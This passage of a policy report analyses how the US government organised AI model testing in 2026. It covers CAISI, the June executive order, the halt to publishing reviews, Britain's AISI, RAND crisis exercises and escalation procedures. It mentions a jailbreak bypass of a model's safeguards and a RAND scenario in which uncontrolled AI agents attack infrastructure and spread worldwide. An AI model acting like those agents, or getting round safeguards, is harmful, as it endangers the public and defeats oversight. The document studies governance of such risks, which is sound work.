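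Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. Fall resigned on 20 July after three months, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then also became acting head, a Commerce spokesperson told Mitchell (*SCOOP*, 2026). In a letter to Lutnick, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, cited reports that the White House had forced Fall out too, but Commerce confirmed only that he had resigned.

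### What the June order changed

The executive order of 2 June 2026 divides the work without mentioning CAISI. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) is the part of Homeland Security that protects civilian networks.

| Task | Who leads | Whom they must consult |
|---|---|---|
| Design classified tests of models' hacking abilities, and a voluntary scheme for early access | Treasury, the NSA and CISA | ONCD, the president's science adviser, and Commerce through NIST |
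| Decide which models are "covered frontier models" | The NSA director | ONCD, the science adviser, CISA and others in Defense |
| Set up a clearinghouse for software flaws | Treasury | ONCD, the NSA and CISA |
| Issue directives to protect civilian government networks | Homeland Security, through CISA | The budget office, the national security adviser and ONCD |

Commerce therefore has a say in how the tests work, but the NSA director does not have to consult it about any particular model. ONCD takes part in all of these tasks but does not lead any of them.

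The order covers only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a dangerous biological virus but was mediocre at finding software flaws would not become a covered frontier model. CAISI's remit included biological and chemical risks, so the order left CAISI with work that nobody else had.

Summaries of the order often get the review period wrong. King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*, a law firm's note, describes government access up to 30 days before public release. The White House text instead allows access up to 30 days before release to "other trusted partners", which can come much earlier than public release. If those partners get a model 60 days before the public, the government could have it 90 days before the public. But 30 days is a maximum, and a developer can decline to take part.

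#### How the draft changed

Trump put off signing the executive order on 21 May, reportedly because of last-minute calls from David Sacks and technology executives, according to Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*. Trump himself cited America's lead over China, as quoted in PBS's *Trump signs executive order*.

The callers won few changes to the order. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, found the signed text nearly identical to a draft that had leaked in May. The main concession was a shorter access period of 30 days, and according to BGR some in the industry had wanted 14. Sean Cooksey, a BGR lobbyist and former counsel to Vice President Vance, thought Sacks had succeeded in delaying the order but lost the argument over it. Officials had earlier compared their plans to an "FDA for AI", after the agency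 that approves medicines, but Lennett notes that the May draft already ruled out compulsory licensing, so the administration had dropped the strictest version of its plan before Trump refused to sign.

The addition of the commerce secretary to the signed order may not reflect a victory in a turf fight. The May draft directed other agencies to consult the director of NIST, who works for the secretary. The signed order changed this to "the Secretary of Commerce, through the Director" of NIST. The change gives Lutnick formal control over what NIST tells other agencies, which a secretary guarding his authority would want. But the order also refers to the secretary of war "through" the head of the NSA and the homeland security secretary "through" the head of CISA, so a drafter may only have been making the wording consistent.

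#### Was the work already being done?

Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, according to the *Journal*'s report, as summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. CAISI was indeed already evaluating models before release, but its lead role covered unclassified work. Comparing a model with the government's own hackers requires classified material and staff with security clearances, which the NSA has.

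Two teams testing the same model can also be better than one, as Bendor and Hammond argued about parallel teams in general. Such teams are most useful when they use different tests and someone compares the results. The order does not require anyone to compare them. It also leaves the unit with the longer record of testing companies' models to contribute through its parent agency's advice.

### The instruction to stop publishing

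Gizmodo reports that the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, was one of the officials who told CAISI to stop publishing its model reviews. The instruction was to last while agencies carried out the order, but CAISI could still test models and share results inside the government.

The halt did not cover everything the unit published, although ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, says the unit stopped publishing its research. NIST lists an evaluation of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that came out a week after the *Journal*'s report, and later evaluations of two more Chinese models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. The unit also kept publishing guidance. In late November it asked for comments on draft methods for measuring "uplift", meaning how much a model improves what a person can do, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating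 SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

The list includes no separate evaluation of an American model since the unit became CAISI, either before or after June. The instruction may therefore have done more to prevent reports on models such as Mythos and Fable 5 than to end an existing series. Khanna also cites reporting that the evaluations of Chinese models no longer covered propaganda and censorship, although the administration had directed CAISI in its own AI Action Plan to study both and publish as appropriate.

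#### The case for secrecy and the case against

Testing agencies have good reasons to withhold prompts, attack code and test questions. Attackers could learn from a detailed report which model to use and which requests get past its safeguards. Published test questions lose their value because developers can train a model to answer them. Publishing a classified benchmark could also reveal which software flaws the NSA knows about. Companies may share more with testers who keep the information confidential.

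Security concerns are a weaker reason to withhold a plain comparison of models. Anthropic had already announced that its new models were exceptionally good at hacking, so attackers would have learned little from a government report confirming it. A report that GPT-5.5 matched Fable 5 on the disputed task, or fell far short, would have helped outsiders judge whether the export controls were fair. It would also have exposed the officials who imposed the controls to criticism, so they have an interest in secrecy whether or not the security concerns are justified.

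Ted Budd, a Republican senator, argued for openness in a letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. He wrote that published tests help researchers and companies, and that CAISI had warned American businesses about security weaknesses in models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He accepted the NSA's role and asked for publication only "to the extent possible". Because Budd supports the administration's wider aims, his letter is better evidence than an opponent's would be that the objection wasn't merely partisan.

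The treatment of Kimi K3 is hard to reconcile with a general fear of helping attackers. In July, CAISI and the British institute published their finding, which any attacker could read, that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. Officials might answer that defenders needed the warning because Kimi K3's weights were available to download and nobody could recall the model. With an American model that only its developer runs, the government can ask for a repair before publishing its findings. That would justify delaying publication until the repair is ready, but not withholding the findings afterwards.

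The original reason for the pause has also weakened. The administration finished its testing framework in August, but in November ABC News was still describing a halt. Either the officials found another security reason, or they preferred to keep control of the results.

### Early access and the missing framework

*The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) cites a CNBC report that by July Anthropic and OpenAI needed the government to approve which partners got early access to their strongest cyber models. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's two sources disagreed.

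The change was probably more gradual than that account suggests. Officials had approved a list of 111 organisations for Mythos before Fable 5 came out, and the June order invites developers to choose trusted partners together with the government. Approval goes further than a joint choice, because it lets the government refuse. A company that had watched Commerce take two of Anthropic's models offline would also be reluctant to treat a "voluntary" process as optional. The White House had said in a social media post, quoted by King & Spalding, that it was not overseeing AI models, because such "government overreach" would chill free speech and innovation.

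The framework might have settled what companies could decline. The order gave agencies 60 days to design it, and they finished in August. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) described the White House and companies preparing secret safety measures that month while members of Congress complained of an "ad-hoc" strategy. CBS News reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September.

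The order calls for the benchmark to be classified, but does not require this for the framework. Publishing the deadlines, the grounds for refusing a partner and the way to contest a decision would not help anyone carry out a cyberattack. If they are not published, a small developer cannot easily tell whether it is getting the same terms as OpenAI, while a company with a friend in the White House can find out more easily.

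### Testing moves towards the White House

The June order gave the Director of National Intelligence no part in testing, but the director, Jay Clayton, was appointed in October to coordinate AI policy. Clayton coordinates the intelligence agencies, including the NSA, but has no ordinary authority over Commerce, so his influence on CAISSI depends on the president's backing.

The plan to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, dates from the same month. A White House official had blamed coordination problems, but according to Reuters, a senior Commerce official said Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross six months earlier to manage the unit jointly with him. Each official was defending an employer, but both could be right if the shared management began in April and then worked badly.

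In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI staff to report informally to one of its offices. This may be a looser version of the October plan or a separate arrangement. Without a written order, outsiders can't tell who may change a test result, so they can't hold that person responsible.

| Change | When it became known | Latest known position |
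|---|---|---|
| CAISI stops publishing model reviews | 9 June | Reports on Chinese models continued; ABC News still described a halt on 8 November |
| The government approves early-access partners | 17 July | The White House calls the scheme voluntary |
| Agencies finish the testing framework | August | Unpublished on 10 September |
| Clayton coordinates AI policy | Early October | Clayton leads the president's Super Intelligence Force |
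| Three CAISSI officials move to the White House | 12 October | A reported plan, without official confirmation |
| CAISSI staff report informally to the White House | 8 November | Two former officials' account; the White House did not answer questions about it |

### Turf or a decision to centralise

The NSA's role can be explained without personal relationships or agency rivalry. Mythos had shown in April that a commercial model could find serious software flaws, and any government would want its best hackers to examine such a model. Biden's administration had given the NSA similar work two years earlier, before the current officials had anything to dispute.

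Rivalry explains the treatment of CAISI better. Cairncross gained influence under the order, helped silence CAISI, whose work overlapped with his, and then stood to become a supervisor of its senior staff. Those steps are consistent with an official building up his office, but also with a cyber director who thought public reports were dangerous and Commerce was badly run. Lutnick's reported invitation counts against the simplest version of the rivalry explanation, since a secretary guarding his territory doesn't usually ask two White House officials to help run it. Agencies also cooperated at a working level, as when the NSA issued joint guidance with CAISI and CISA in October on preparing for AI incidents.

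If Trump had a plan to centralise testing, he could have carried it out quickly, because agencies obey him promptly when he makes a wish clear. Within weeks of the campaign to rename AI, the NSA had a "Super Intelligence Security Center" and Commerce had renamed its testing unit. Control over testing changed in a much less orderly way. The June order gave the lead to Treasury, the NSA and CISA. By mid-October, Clayton had a coordinating role, and Kratsios and Cairncross were about to take over some of CAISSI's senior staff. The testing unit had had only an acting director since Fall resigned in July.

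This fits the pattern Wilfrid Kohl found in 1975, in which bureaucratic politics flourishes when a president has no clear view of what he wants. Trump wanted both light regulation and protection from dangerous models, but had not said how to weigh one against the other. Power moved towards the White House because he signed the order and appointed Clayton. The overlap in tasks, and the fact that the government's existing testers could no longer speak publicly, are probably better explained by rivalry among his officials. Most of the evidence for that rivalry comes from anonymous officials, so this explanation could change. If a written order put the NSA's and CAISI's tests under Clayton and the other offices dropped out, that would suggest centralising was the plan from the start.

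### The British institute

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) began in November 2023, the same month as its American counterpart, CAISI. Like CAISI, it is part of an ordinary government department, the one for science and technology, and it is no more independent in law. But it has about eight times as much funding, and Transformer describes it as its government's primary office for overseeing frontier AI, so a company with a worrying test result knows to take it there.

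AISI has been close to the intelligence agencies from the start. The head of GCHQ sat on the advisory board of the task force that became the institute, and AISI works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ. British intelligence officials advise the civilian testing body, which makes the decisions. In the United States, the June order instead leaves decisions to a group that includes an intelligence agency, and the civilian testers' parent agency advises that group.

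AISI also publishes more about Western models, though not everything. In May 2024 it released results for five leading models under colour names such as "Red" and "Purple", so readers could learn what the technology could do without attackers learning which product to choose. It keeps some of its methods confidential and withholds results that would endanger security. CAISI could publish its results with the same limits.

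The comparison makes Britain look somewhat better than it should. Most of the companies AISI tests are American, so a harsh report carries little political risk for British ministers, whereas an American official who publishes one may hear from the company's chief executive and from the president. AISI also has no power to stop a release, and its access has depended on companies' goodwill. Lutnick's June letter to Anthropic contained no obvious exception for an allied government's testers.

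### What testers gain and lose by being close to power

Testers who work near decision makers can answer their questions the same day, learn which decisions are coming, and test what matters for them. In June the White House sent Amazon's warning to the Treasury secretary instead of CAISI, which it might not have done if CAISI's director had worked nearby. Some people told the Associated Press that closeness to Trump could bring the unit more prominence and money.

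Others feared that officials would alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. The pressure could be subtle, since a tester who knows that the president has just praised a company may describe a borderline result more gently or postpone a test. If the testers come to think like the rest of the White House, the president also loses the separate views that different agencies provide.

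Putting testers inside the White House can still be worthwhile, even if pressure makes them flag fewer dangerous models. As a rough example, suppose independent testers flag 90 per cent of dangerous models, but only 40 per cent of their warnings reach someone with authority in time. The government then acts on 36 per cent of dangerous models. If testers inside the White House flag only half of the dangerous models but get 90 per cent of their warnings through, the government acts on 45 per cent.

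When testers find nothing wrong, the White House team's report is less reassuring than the independent team's. Suppose one model in five is dangerous, and both teams wrongly flag one safe model in ten. The chance that a model is dangerous is then under 3 per cent after a clean report from the independent team, but about 12 per cent after one from the White House team. A hospital deciding whether to rely on a model would have good reason to prefer the independent report.

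If test results are published, Congress, journalists and other companies can press officials to act. If publication raised the share of independent warnings that officials act on from 40 to 60 per cent, the government would act on 54 per cent of dangerous models, more than with the White House team, and clean reports would keep their value. America's car-safety regulator already publishes its crash-test results. Crash ratings don't help anyone cause a crash, but details of an attack on a model could help others repeat it. This suggests publishing a model's score and how it compares with rivals, but not the method of attack.

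How much companies trust the testers also depends on the arrangement. OpenAI called for a stronger CAISI in June, which was in its interest because a small technical office with no power to block a model is an undemanding regulator. But developers also have reason to show such an office their worst results early. They would have less reason if the same people advised the White House on which companies may sell to whom.

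## Crisis exercises and procedures prepared in advance

When Amazon's warning about Fable 5 reached the White House in June 2026, officials had about a day to decide who would assess it, which law to use and what to demand of Anthropic. A government can settle some of these questions beforehand by rehearsing a crisis or agreeing on procedures. The RAND Corporation, a research organisation, runs a series of rehearsals called "Day After AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at any intellectual task. Girven, who works on the series, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios by late 2025, and RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now reports hundreds of simulations.

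### What RAND's players did

Each run summarised here simulates a meeting of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the president on security. Ten to 16 people usually take part, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser. The players hear a briefing on a crisis 12 to 18 months in the future, discuss their options and recommend a course of action to the president. Then the crisis changes, usually for the worse, and they do it again. A run takes two hours and needs no preparation.

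*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise that opens with a huge cyberattack on driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and power and water systems. Twenty-six people have died in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the scenario, players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack and are spreading around the world.

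Players' first recommendations depended on whom they blamed. If they blamed China, they saw an act of war and wanted to act before any Chinese move on Taiwan, but if they blamed a rogue AI, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks. A government can hardly do both, so players also looked for steps worth taking whoever was responsible, such as isolating suspect data centres.

Players in every run wanted to switch off the riskiest machines and leave the rest running. They doubted that the government knew which machines those were, or could get their manufacturers to cooperate in time. They also wanted people who could examine an unfamiliar AI model quickly, and many noted that most such people work for AI companies. Two groups discussed what to tell the public and could not agree. Some players wanted civilians to destroy dangerous machines, but others feared that civilians would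 wreck equipment the country needed.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) covers six runs of an exercise about a different crisis. China starts a $200 billion programme to build AGI within a year, and then an American company announces that it has already built AGI and asks for government help. Players had to judge whether the company was right. Those who worried most about China wanted to speed up American work or hold back China's, while those who worried more about the technology would have given up some of America's lead for an understanding with Beijing. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports ten runs of an exercise in which an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic. The 119 participants debated whether to restrict AI models or target the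 particular groups that might misuse them. Their top request was better biological surveillance.

In 2025, players were already asking for a fast technical check and a way to restrict part of a system, both of which officials could have used in June 2026. This is some evidence that the exercises find real gaps, but it is weakened by RAND's decision to write an unidentified attacker and an unproven claim into the scenarios, which nearly guaranteed that players would ask for better analysis.

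### What a role-played meeting leaves out

RAND asked for "light roleplay" in the robot scenario, so players spoke for the interests of their assigned post but did not have to stick to them. A player acting as commerce secretary could hand model testing to the NSA and lose nothing, while a real secretary would lose staff and standing, and might remember how the NSA behaved last time. Even if players seldom fight over turf, that doesn't show that officials would also avoid such fights.

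The exercise format also removes several problems that decided the outcome of earlier cases. The facilitator has already called everyone together, so no warning can be held up on the way, as the FAA's letter was at the NTIA. No chief executive phones one of the players the night before. All the players hear the same expert, so no agency starts with better information than the rest.

Of the 50 people in the four robot runs of the game, 17 were current or former officials and 33 were analysts. One group of 12 included a single official, while all 11 people in another group were officials. Comparing these two groups might have shown whether government experience changes the advice, but Smith and colleagues report which subjects came up, not how many players backed each option. The game also stops before the advice takes effect, so nobody can tell whether it was good.

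A failure in one of these games is more informative than a success, because the players are cooperative, the room is calm and nobody's career is at risk. If experienced officials still can't think of an office that could switch off a particular class of machine, the real government probably doesn't have a usable one. But the government may coordinate badly in a real crisis even if the players coordinate smoothly in the game.

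RAND could study the effect of relationships directly by giving half the groups a warning from an executive the players know and the other half the same warning from a stranger. If 60 per cent of groups acted on the stranger's warning and 80 per cent on the familiar executive's, detecting that difference reliably would take about 80 groups of each kind. The total of about 160 games may be smaller than the "hundreds" of simulations already run. The familiar executive would have to be someone the players had worked with, because they won't trust a person just because a card tells them to.

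Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, co-hosted a full-day exercise in spring 2025. *AI National Security Scenarios*, a report by the think tank CIGI, describes the exercise and calls its own findings preliminary.

### Planning without a forecast

Rehearsing one crisis at a time prepares a government only for the crises someone anticipated. Mengesha and colleagues propose preparing for many at once through capability-based planning, a method taken from defence planning. Planners start by identifying what a government must be able to do, without specifying which crisis will require it.

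Their case against prediction rests partly on uncertainty about AI and partly on how governments rank risks. Experts' estimates of when advanced AI will arrive differ by orders of magnitude. Britain's national security risk assessment leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away, or that officials think less likely than 1 in 100,000 a year. A planner who must supply a likelihood will therefore either omit the strangest dangers or make up a number. Even the most likely scenario will probably not happen as written.

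The method works as follows:

1. Planners choose broad classes of threat. The paper has four: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, AI-assisted biological threats and AI-assisted cyberattacks.
2. For each class they pick three yes-or-no questions. For cyberattacks, these are whether somebody intends the harm, whether only a few actors have the capability, and whether the AI acts without human approval. Three questions give eight combinations, and the planners look for a scenario to fit each one.
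3. They list capabilities as an action and a target. "Contain" and "deployment", for instance, make up the ability to cut off a model that is already in use.
4. They check each capability against each scenario. Does the scenario call for it? Could a competent government improvise it in time? Would the response fail without it? They then score its effectiveness and its side effects from 1 to 3.
5. They apply a decision rule. A "no-regret" rule counts the scenarios in which a capability helps at least partly and does no severe harm.

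The team has tried this on only 13 of its 65 capabilities, with its own members as raters, and treats the results as tentative. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked highest under nearly every rule, but such coordination seems to help only a little in most scenarios and rarely to resolve a crisis by itself. When the team counted only measures strong enough to change the course of a crisis, mobilising institutions qualified in 4 per cent of scenarios, compared with 32 per cent for containing a deployed model.

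Some loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 of the 13 capabilities, with no substitute for any of them. Mengesha and colleagues infer that a government with a partial set may in effect have nothing. That inference depends heavily on rough judgments. If each "no substitute" rating has a 90 per cent chance of being right, and the errors are independent, the chance that all 12 are right is 28 per cent.

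Planning without predictions also implicitly treats every scenario as equally likely. Suppose a library has 28 scenarios, and one capability helps in 14 of them while another helps in four different ones. A simple count strongly favours the first capability. But if those four scenarios are each ten times as likely as any of the others, the second capability covers 40/64 of the total probability, or 63 per cent, and the first covers only 22 per cent. The paper acknowledges that a library's make-up acts as a weighting. Its example is an American list of 15 planning scenarios, 12 of them about terrorism, which skewed the capabilities that planners asked for. Equal weights are reasonable when nobody knows anything about the odds, but officials knew something about the odds of AI-assisted hacking by April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos.

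### A lead agency and an open reporting route

An official who receives a report outside office hours needs to know what to do with it, and a list of capabilities doesn't cover that. The paper's most practical suggestion is to name a lead institution for each type of crisis in advance, which costs little. It cites Chatham House research that found governments built their response networks during the 2007–08 financial crisis, WannaCry and COVID-19 instead of beforehand. The research shows a common weakness, but not how much better the responses would have been with a named lead.

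A single lead agency is also easier to capture. A company needs to win over only one agency instead of five, and can offer that agency's staff their next jobs. The lead agency might also miss dangers outside its own field. Jost's findings support systems in which agencies can challenge each other's work, so the lead should have to collect other agencies' views and should not be able to withhold them from the president.

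A fixed reporting route would make knowing the Treasury secretary less useful. A university researcher and a chief executive would send the same form to the same desk. Staff there would log the time and pass copies to the government's testers and to whichever agency has the legal power to act. If an executive telephoned a minister anyway, the minister's office would record the call in the same log.

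Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* that reports should be compulsory because developers have little reason to disclose the dangers they find. California has required incident reports from frontier developers since January 2026 and the European Union since August, and New York will do so from January 2027. These rules apply to developers, so they would do little for an outsider who discovers a danger. International aviation rules, which call for near misses to be investigated without blame, offer a model for encouraging candour. But a reporting route open to anyone would also attract mistaken reports and malicious ones from rivals, all of which someone would have to review.

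### Triggers agreed in advance

A trigger is a condition that starts a response automatically, so nobody has to argue at the time about whether a case is serious enough. The World Health Organization's rules work this way for a few diseases. For example, a country must report even a single case of smallpox.

Gomez and colleagues wrote eight criteria for escalating AI incidents to the international level and tested them on ten cases. Five cases qualified for escalation, two for a lower-level alert, and three were discarded. In one of the discarded cases, OpenAI allegedly did not tell the authorities after its systems flagged violent conversations with a user who later carried out a school shooting. The criteria require that AI helped to cause the harm. Here it was only a possible source of warning, so the alleged failure to report fell outside the procedure.

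The laws have wider gaps. Under the paper's interpretation of California's law, the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only once it has led to death, injury or property damage. The EU's definition of a serious incident also mostly requires harm. The Fable 5 bypass would probably have triggered nothing under rules like these, because nobody had been hurt. The paper's own list of incidents for immediate escalation might also have missed it. The list covers help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, stolen weights and loss of control by the developer, but not help with hacking. The bypass would more likely have counted as a near miss and produced an alert.

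Triggers also give people a reason to stay just below them. If a score of 80 on a hacking test starts a review, a developer has a reason to submit a version that scores 79. Officials can also argue about whether a model has reached the trigger, just as they would have argued about the danger. These problems are smaller when a trigger starts only an examination and people decide whether to restrict the model. A false alarm then wastes some of the testers' time, but a hospital doesn't lose its software.

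### One reviewer or two

Suppose 100 reports arrive and 10 describe real dangers. A reviewer misses 30 per cent of the real ones and wrongly confirms 10 per cent of the rest. Working alone, that reviewer catches seven real dangers and raises nine false alarms.

With two independent reviewers, the chance of acting depends on whether one or both must call for action. If either can trigger it, a real danger is missed only when both reviewers miss it, which happens 0.3 × 0.3 = 9 per cent of the time, so the chance of acting is 91 per cent. Both reviewers clear a harmless model 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 per cent of the time, so the chance of acting on one is 19 per cent. If both must agree, the chance of acting falls to 0.7 × 0.7 = 49 per cent for a real danger and 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 per cent for a harmless model.

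| Rule for acting | Real dangers caught, out of 10 | False alarms, out of 90 | Share of actions that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 7.0 | 9.0 | 44% |
| Either of two | 9.1 | 17.1 | 35% |
| Both of two | 4.9 | 0.9 | 84% |
| Two, plus a third if they disagree | 7.8 | 2.5 | 76% |

Letting either reviewer trigger action catches 4.2 more dangers than requiring both to agree, but causes 16.2 more false alarms. It is the better rule if missing a danger does more than about four times as much harm as a false alarm. That is easily true when the action is a three-day pause on one feature, but may not be when it is a worldwide ban lasting months. So a government could let either reviewer start a short pause and require wider agreement to extend it. Having a third reviewer decide cases where the first two disagree catches more dangers and causes fewer false alarms than relying on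 a single reviewer.

All of this depends on the reviewers making separate mistakes. If both judge only from the same company's report, they will both miss a danger when the report leaves out the alarming test, and both confirm a danger that the report exaggerates. In the extreme case they always agree, and either rule gives the same result as one reviewer, with seven dangers caught and nine false alarms. Officials who see two signatures will think the finding is 84 per cent likely to be true when the right figure is 44. If the NSA only read Amazon's findings in June and didn't test Fable 5 itself, its opinion should have added little to Amazon's.

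At least one reviewer should therefore test the model directly, preferably before reading the developer's account. Direct testing takes longer and needs access that the developer may not want to give.

An open reporting route also changes these figures. If it brought in 1,000 reports, 20 of them real, the stricter rule, which requires both reviewers to agree, would confirm 9.8 real dangers and 9.8 false ones. Half of the confirmed findings would be wrong, even though the reviewers were as accurate as before. Somebody would have to screen out the weakest reports before they reached the reviewers.

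### A deadline for checking

A deadline prevents an agency from holding a report indefinitely, and it gives leaders who want to act at once a definite time to wait for. The evidence that deadlines help is indirect. The Vulnerabilities Equities Process has them, but too few of its decisions are public to show whether they work. In RAND's moonshot runs, players who thought that the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted measures that would have cut short the government's normal process. Leaders who feel that urgency may accept a three-day wait where they would ignore an open-ended review.

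It is hard to decide what should happen by default when the deadline passes. If the model stays on sale, its developer gains by answering the testers slowly, but if a restriction takes effect automatically, an agency that dislikes the developer can get one by doing nothing. The default could depend on who caused the delay. A developer that withheld access would face a temporary restriction. If the testers were late, any restriction would lapse unless a named official renewed it in writing.

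Short deadlines also produce shallow tests, and a reviewer who has found nothing in three days may report that there is nothing to find. The form should include a space for reviewers to list what they did not have time to try.

### Legal tools between a warning and a shutdown

In *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus*, Hodgson, Horton and Malone (2025) urged policymakers to set up a framework for decisions about AI-enabled cyberattacks before they needed one. Seven months later, officials resorted to export law to deal with the Fable 5 bypass. A statute with graded powers could have let them order a repair by a set date, block one kind of request or limit a model to vetted users.

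The 5G dispute is the best evidence that partial restrictions help, though officials could not set buffer zones around airports until phone companies shared data about their transmitters. An official who wants to restrict part of an AI service needs similar facts about who uses it and which functions the developer can turn off separately. Without those facts, officials would still end up shutting down the whole service, even under a law that allows partial restrictions.

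Mild powers are easier to abuse because each use attracts less attention. A department could threaten an unfriendly company with a string of small orders, or give a friendly one the mildest order every time. An attacker might also find a way to use switches built into products. Players in two of RAND's robot runs objected to shutdown switches on security and civil rights grounds.

### Recorded dissent

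George (1972) argued in *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy* that presidents should make use of disagreement among their officials. Under multiple advocacy, someone must argue for each serious option, and the weaker side must get enough staff, information and access to make its case. A manager (George had the national security adviser in mind) must watch for breakdowns in the process and correct them before the president chooses. The manager should not also advise on policy, defend it in public or carry it out, because anyone with a favourite option will find it hard to give the others a fair hearing.

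One of George's examples shows how a procedure can bring up an option that officials would rather avoid. Within the government, only the Army really wanted to keep biological weapons. Neither the secretary of defense nor the secretary of state would accept the political damage of proposing to give them up, so the question did not reach President Nixon until his White House ordered a formal study that brought it to him. Nixon then renounced the weapons.

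In 1954, officials argued vigorously over whether to rescue French forces at Dien Bien Phu in Vietnam, and President Eisenhower decided against it. George thinks multiple advocacy worked unusually well here, but finds that none of the participants had adequate analysis to support their arguments. Five officials debating a jailbreak that none of them had tested would have the same problem. George also acknowledges that crises strain the system when a leader most needs it, and that the evidence comes from a narrow set of decisions about foreign commitments and the use of force.

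Destler (1972) replied in *Comment* that George had carefully defined the manager's job but had not explained where the manager would get the power to do it. A cabinet secretary can ignore a neutral referee who has no influence with the president, and an official who has that influence will want to use it. Moens, who studied President Carter's foreign policy, thinks this happened to Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, who began by brokering other people's views and came to advocate his own.

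Written dissent would be easier for everyone to carry out than George's full system. Before a decision, each agency would write a paragraph saying whether it agrees and what evidence would change its mind, and the decision maker would receive the paragraphs unedited. Under that rule, the deputy secretary of defense would have received Ray Pollari's doubts during the Clipper dispute. The rule would work best early, because positions harden. Destler quotes Theodore Sorensen, who observed that a president is slow to overrule a cabinet officer whose pride or prestige is already committed.

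However, dissent can become a ritual. George cites James Thomson's account of the Vietnam years, in which officials tamed their devil's advocates by letting them speak and then carrying on as before. Written objections are also easy to leak, and people who know that their words will go on file may write to protect themselves, or object to everything so that they can't be blamed for any failure.

### Reviewing the decision afterwards

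Every emergency restriction could expire on a fixed date unless an official renews it and gives a reason. The FAA's monthly exemptions in the 5G dispute worked roughly like this. However, a developer may stall in the hope that the order will lapse. Officials who imposed a restriction are poor judges of whether it was necessary, so someone else should review it.

Plans, like orders, need to be reviewed. Mengesha and colleagues want governments to revisit their scenarios at points agreed in advance, such as when a new AI capability emerges. The American planning scenarios, written in the mid-2000s, continued to shape the government's list of capabilities long after the threats had changed.

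Reviews tend to cover only cases in which the government acted, because those are the cases that anger companies. Under the rule that both reviewers must agree, officials would reject about 94 of the 100 reports, including five that describe real dangers. Retesting 20 of the rejected reports, chosen at random, would find about one of those five on average. Over several years, the retests would show officials how often their reviewers miss a real danger, which they could otherwise learn only from an attack.
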